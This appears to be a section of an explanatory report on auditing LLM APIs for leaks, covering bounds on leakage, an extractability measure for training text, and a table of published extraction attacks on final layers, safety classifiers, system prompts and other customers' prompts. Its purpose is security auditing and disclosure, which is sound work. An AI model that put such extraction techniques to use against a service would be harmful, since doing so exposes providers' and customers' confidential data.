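A well-designed audit can cost much less than an exhaustive one. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a text was in a model's training data by observing how added context changes the model's most likely output. Detection stopped improving at 16 tokens per sequence, which is less than 2% of a 1,000-token document.

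The auditor should measure timing and rounding on the real service, or on a copy with realistic traffic, because both can change when a server handles several requests at once. A provider can also check directly that its software subtracts the largest logit before adding any bias.

An audit describes the API only as it was at the time. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Outside examiners may not know that anything has changed, but they can check whether the model still behaves like the one they tested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one such check and tests it on models with compressed weights or further training, complete replacements, and three commercial APIs. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its factual knowledge. A mismatch shows that an API behaves differently from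 the reference model under the tested conditions, but not why.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful test gives a lower bound on a leak, because customers can learn at least as much as the test recovered. A better method might recover more, so a failed test doesn't give an upper bound.

Serpa and colleagues were able to test 346 of their 363 models, and 296 of those disclosed the planted code. Partway through the study, the researchers left their testing agent to work alone for about five and a half hours, and it obtained the code from 59 models that had not yet disclosed it. If they had stopped before this step, those 59 models would have looked secure. The 50 models that never disclosed the code may also be vulnerable to methods nobody tried.

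An upper bound requires a proof that covers every possible method. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine such a proof with a test, for systems that protect training records by adding noise to a model's predictions. In a typical design, the owner divides the training data among many models, which vote on the answer to each query. The system adds noise to the vote counts and returns the winner. The upper bound is ε, the differential privacy parameter.

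To find a lower bound, the auditor compares the system's output with and without one record, over many runs. Suppose a certain set of outputs occurs with probability at least p₁ when the record is included and at most p₀ when it is not. Then

ε ≥ ln[(p₁ − δ) / p₀]

where δ is a small allowance in the relaxed definition of differential privacy. The auditor takes p₁ and p₀ from confidence intervals, so that a lucky run is unlikely to look like a leak.

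For example, if p₁ is 0.60, p₀ is 0.30 and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the proven upper bound on ε is 2, the true value lies between 0.69 and 2. But if the proven upper bound is 0.5, there is almost certainly a mistake in the proof or the software.

A wide gap between the bounds can mean that the proof is too pessimistic or that the test is too weak. Chadha and colleagues calculated the exact leakage for particular vote counts and found that it was lower than the standard proofs allowed, so part of the gap came from the proofs being too pessimistic.

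They also found that attackers who could choose their queries learned much more than those limited to ordinary ones. An auditor who tests an API only with typical customer requests could therefore miss most of a leak.

The auditor also can't add up the lower bounds from several queries, because two answers that each reveal at least one bit may reveal the same bit. Testing every possible sequence of answers is impractical, since 100 queries with ten possible answers each have 10^100 possible sequences. Chadha and colleagues used Rényi differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy in which the results for separate queries do add up. An auditor who has no such measure for a secret like a model's final layer has to run the test on a whole history of queries and answers.

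### The cost of extracting a passage

Liu and colleagues designed (l, b)-inextractability, a measure of how easily users can extract training text. An API satisfies it if a user needs at least 2^b attempts, on average, to extract any protected passage of at least l tokens.

To estimate b, the auditor gives the model the protected text and records where each correct next token ranks among all the possible ones. If the correct token ranks r-th, at least r − 1 others are always as likely or more likely, so no temperature or sampling limit can raise its probability above 1/r. For a whole passage, the maximum probability is

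p = 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

and b is −log2(p). For example, a passage whose four tokens rank 1, 2, 1 and 4 has a probability of at most 1/8. Its b is 3, and extracting it takes at least eight attempts on average. The most easily extracted passage determines the result for the whole API.

This method covers all temperatures and sampling limits at once, while a test with fixed settings can miss a leak. In one comparison, an earlier measure that sampled only from the top 40 tokens found about 1.5% of passages extractable, even with 100,000 attempts. It could not detect any passage containing a token ranked 41st or lower.

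The definition covers every possible attacker, but the estimate assumes that the best prompt is the text that comes before the passage. This prompt beat even specially optimised ones in the researchers' experiments, but someone might find a better one. If the API shows only the top m probabilities, the estimate also uses the ordinary probability of any lower-ranked token instead of 1/r. I would therefore treat it as a cautious estimate, not as proof that an API is safe.

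A high b can also be less reassuring if the company has many passages to protect. Extracting one particular passage with b = 32 takes about 4 billion attempts, but if an attacker would accept any of a million such passages, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 4,300 attempts.

Liu and colleagues used the measure to compare defences for an open Llama model and a collection of books. At b = 32, 20% of the books' text could be extracted from the original model. Further training, partly aimed at reducing word-for-word copying, lowered this to 0.4%, and adding API limits lowered it to 0.03%.

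The formula requires a known text, so it can't measure leaks of a hidden dimension or a classifier's rule. An auditor can still express those leaks as a cost and assume the attacker will choose the most revealing settings the API permits.

### The audit table

The table shows what published studies suggest about the API with twelve features. The first column includes an example threshold for each secret, but a real company would choose its own thresholds.

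| Secret and threshold for compromise | Everything except logit bias | Everything except logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, with an error below 0.001 per weight after a change of coordinates | No published result | Reached for a small model with 512 tokens (Chen and Gong) |
| Hidden dimension, within 10% | Reached for 12 of 32 open models (Ellis and colleagues) | Logits recoverable at 3.7 queries each, which is enough to calculate it (Carlini and colleagues) |
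| Number of layers, within 25% | Average errors of 25% and 53% in two tests on larger open models (Ellis and colleagues) | No published result |
| Safety classifier, with a copy that makes mostly the same decisions | Reached for three commercial systems (Yao and colleagues) | Same |
| System prompt, with a planted code disclosed in full | Reached for 296 of 346 models (Serpa and colleagues) | Same |
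| Training text, with a passage extracted in 2^32 attempts | Estimated at 20% of the text of a book collection, for one open model (Liu and colleagues) | Some models have reproduced training text (Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work) |
| Another customer's prompt, in any part | 16 bits of a planted prompt, through a reseller (Sun and colleagues) | Same |
| A privately trained skill, at least half of it | 96% of a gain in school mathematics, from written solutions (Nie and colleagues) | Same |

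"Same" means the method uses only features that both sets include. The results come from different models and interfaces, so the auditor can use them to decide which tests to run first, but not to predict what this API would leak. For instance, the invented API might give every customer a separate cache, which would block the method in the seventh row.

A third column, for customers who alternate between the two sets, would contain no published results of its own, but these customers could use every method in the other two columns. The ban therefore doesn't stop them from estimating the number of layers with one set and trying to recover the final layer with the other.

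The final layer is worth testing again because the only result comes from a very small model. The auditor could repeat the experiment on an open model with a realistic vocabulary size and calculate what the attack would cost. If the company considered that cost too low, it could remove logit bias.

### Permission and the auditor's own access

An outside examiner who tests for a leak may obtain the secret information, so they should get permission first, as Carlini and colleagues did. Without permission, an examiner can still test an open model behind a copy of the API. Some checks on a live service also carry little risk. The *KBF* study, for example, sent a small number of harmless factual questions and did not name the platforms it audited.

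ETSI requires companies to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues also disclosed their attack to several popular services that were not vulnerable to it, since a variant might work against them. They argued for publishing the details after companies had put mitigations in place, because attackers could find such a simple weakness on their own. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same leak, which supports this argument.

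The auditor's records can also leak the model's internals, since anyone who obtained a complete table of logits from an audit could calculate the final layer without querying the API. Deleting the data after the audit reduces this risk, but collecting less of it is safer.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) studied this problem for audits that test whether a model treats groups of people differently. Some existing methods reconstruct the model and then measure its bias, which leaves the auditor with a copy of the model. Ajarra and Basu instead compare the model's answers across groups and estimate only the differences. In their experiments, the estimates were accurate even though several different models would have fitted the same answers.

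They also proved that choosing a limited set of comparisons that identifies the model is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't guarantee that an auditor learns nothing else. The researchers also describe a basic trade-off between confidentiality and reliable auditing.

An API auditor can apply the same principle by stopping once the question is answered. Carlini and colleagues did this when they left the final layers of three OpenAI models unrecovered. A provider could go further by running the tests itself and giving an examiner only the error and the cost, but the examiner would have to trust the provider's figures.

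Even an examiner who runs the tests can't be sure of seeing what customers see, because a provider could make the API less revealing for the examiner's account. Ajarra and Basu considered a similar problem, in which a model's owner alters answers to hide unfairness. One version of their method still works if the owner corrupts each comparison with probability below one half. For a leak audit, a simpler precaution is to agree that the examiner will send some tests from ordinary accounts the provider can't identify.

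### What standards and laboratories require

The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI assets | Required |
| Assess the risks of each new or changed setting | Required |
| Apply controls against attacks through an API offered to outsiders | Required |
| Test models for security before release | Required |
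| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Required |
| Check whether outputs let users reverse-engineer non-public parts of the model or training data | Recommended |
| Use independent security testers | Recommended |
| Repeat security tests after a major update | Recommended |

A company must therefore protect its API, but the standard only recommends checking whether the outputs reveal the model's internals. The standard's example of a suitable control is a rate limit, which slows an attack but may not prevent it. A company could probably meet every requirement without measuring what its API's features reveal in combination. Requiring this measurement would be reasonable for any API that offers logprobs or logit bias, given how cheaply researchers exploited the two in 2024.

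European standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. But Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK government would update its code of practice on AI security to match this one.

Frontier laboratories have published less about their own requirements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's API documentation lists the settings a model rejects, but does not appear to describe how the companies test the combinations they allow. OpenAI's cooperation with Carlini and colleagues is a good precedent for outside audits, but it was an arrangement with one research team rather than a standing policy.
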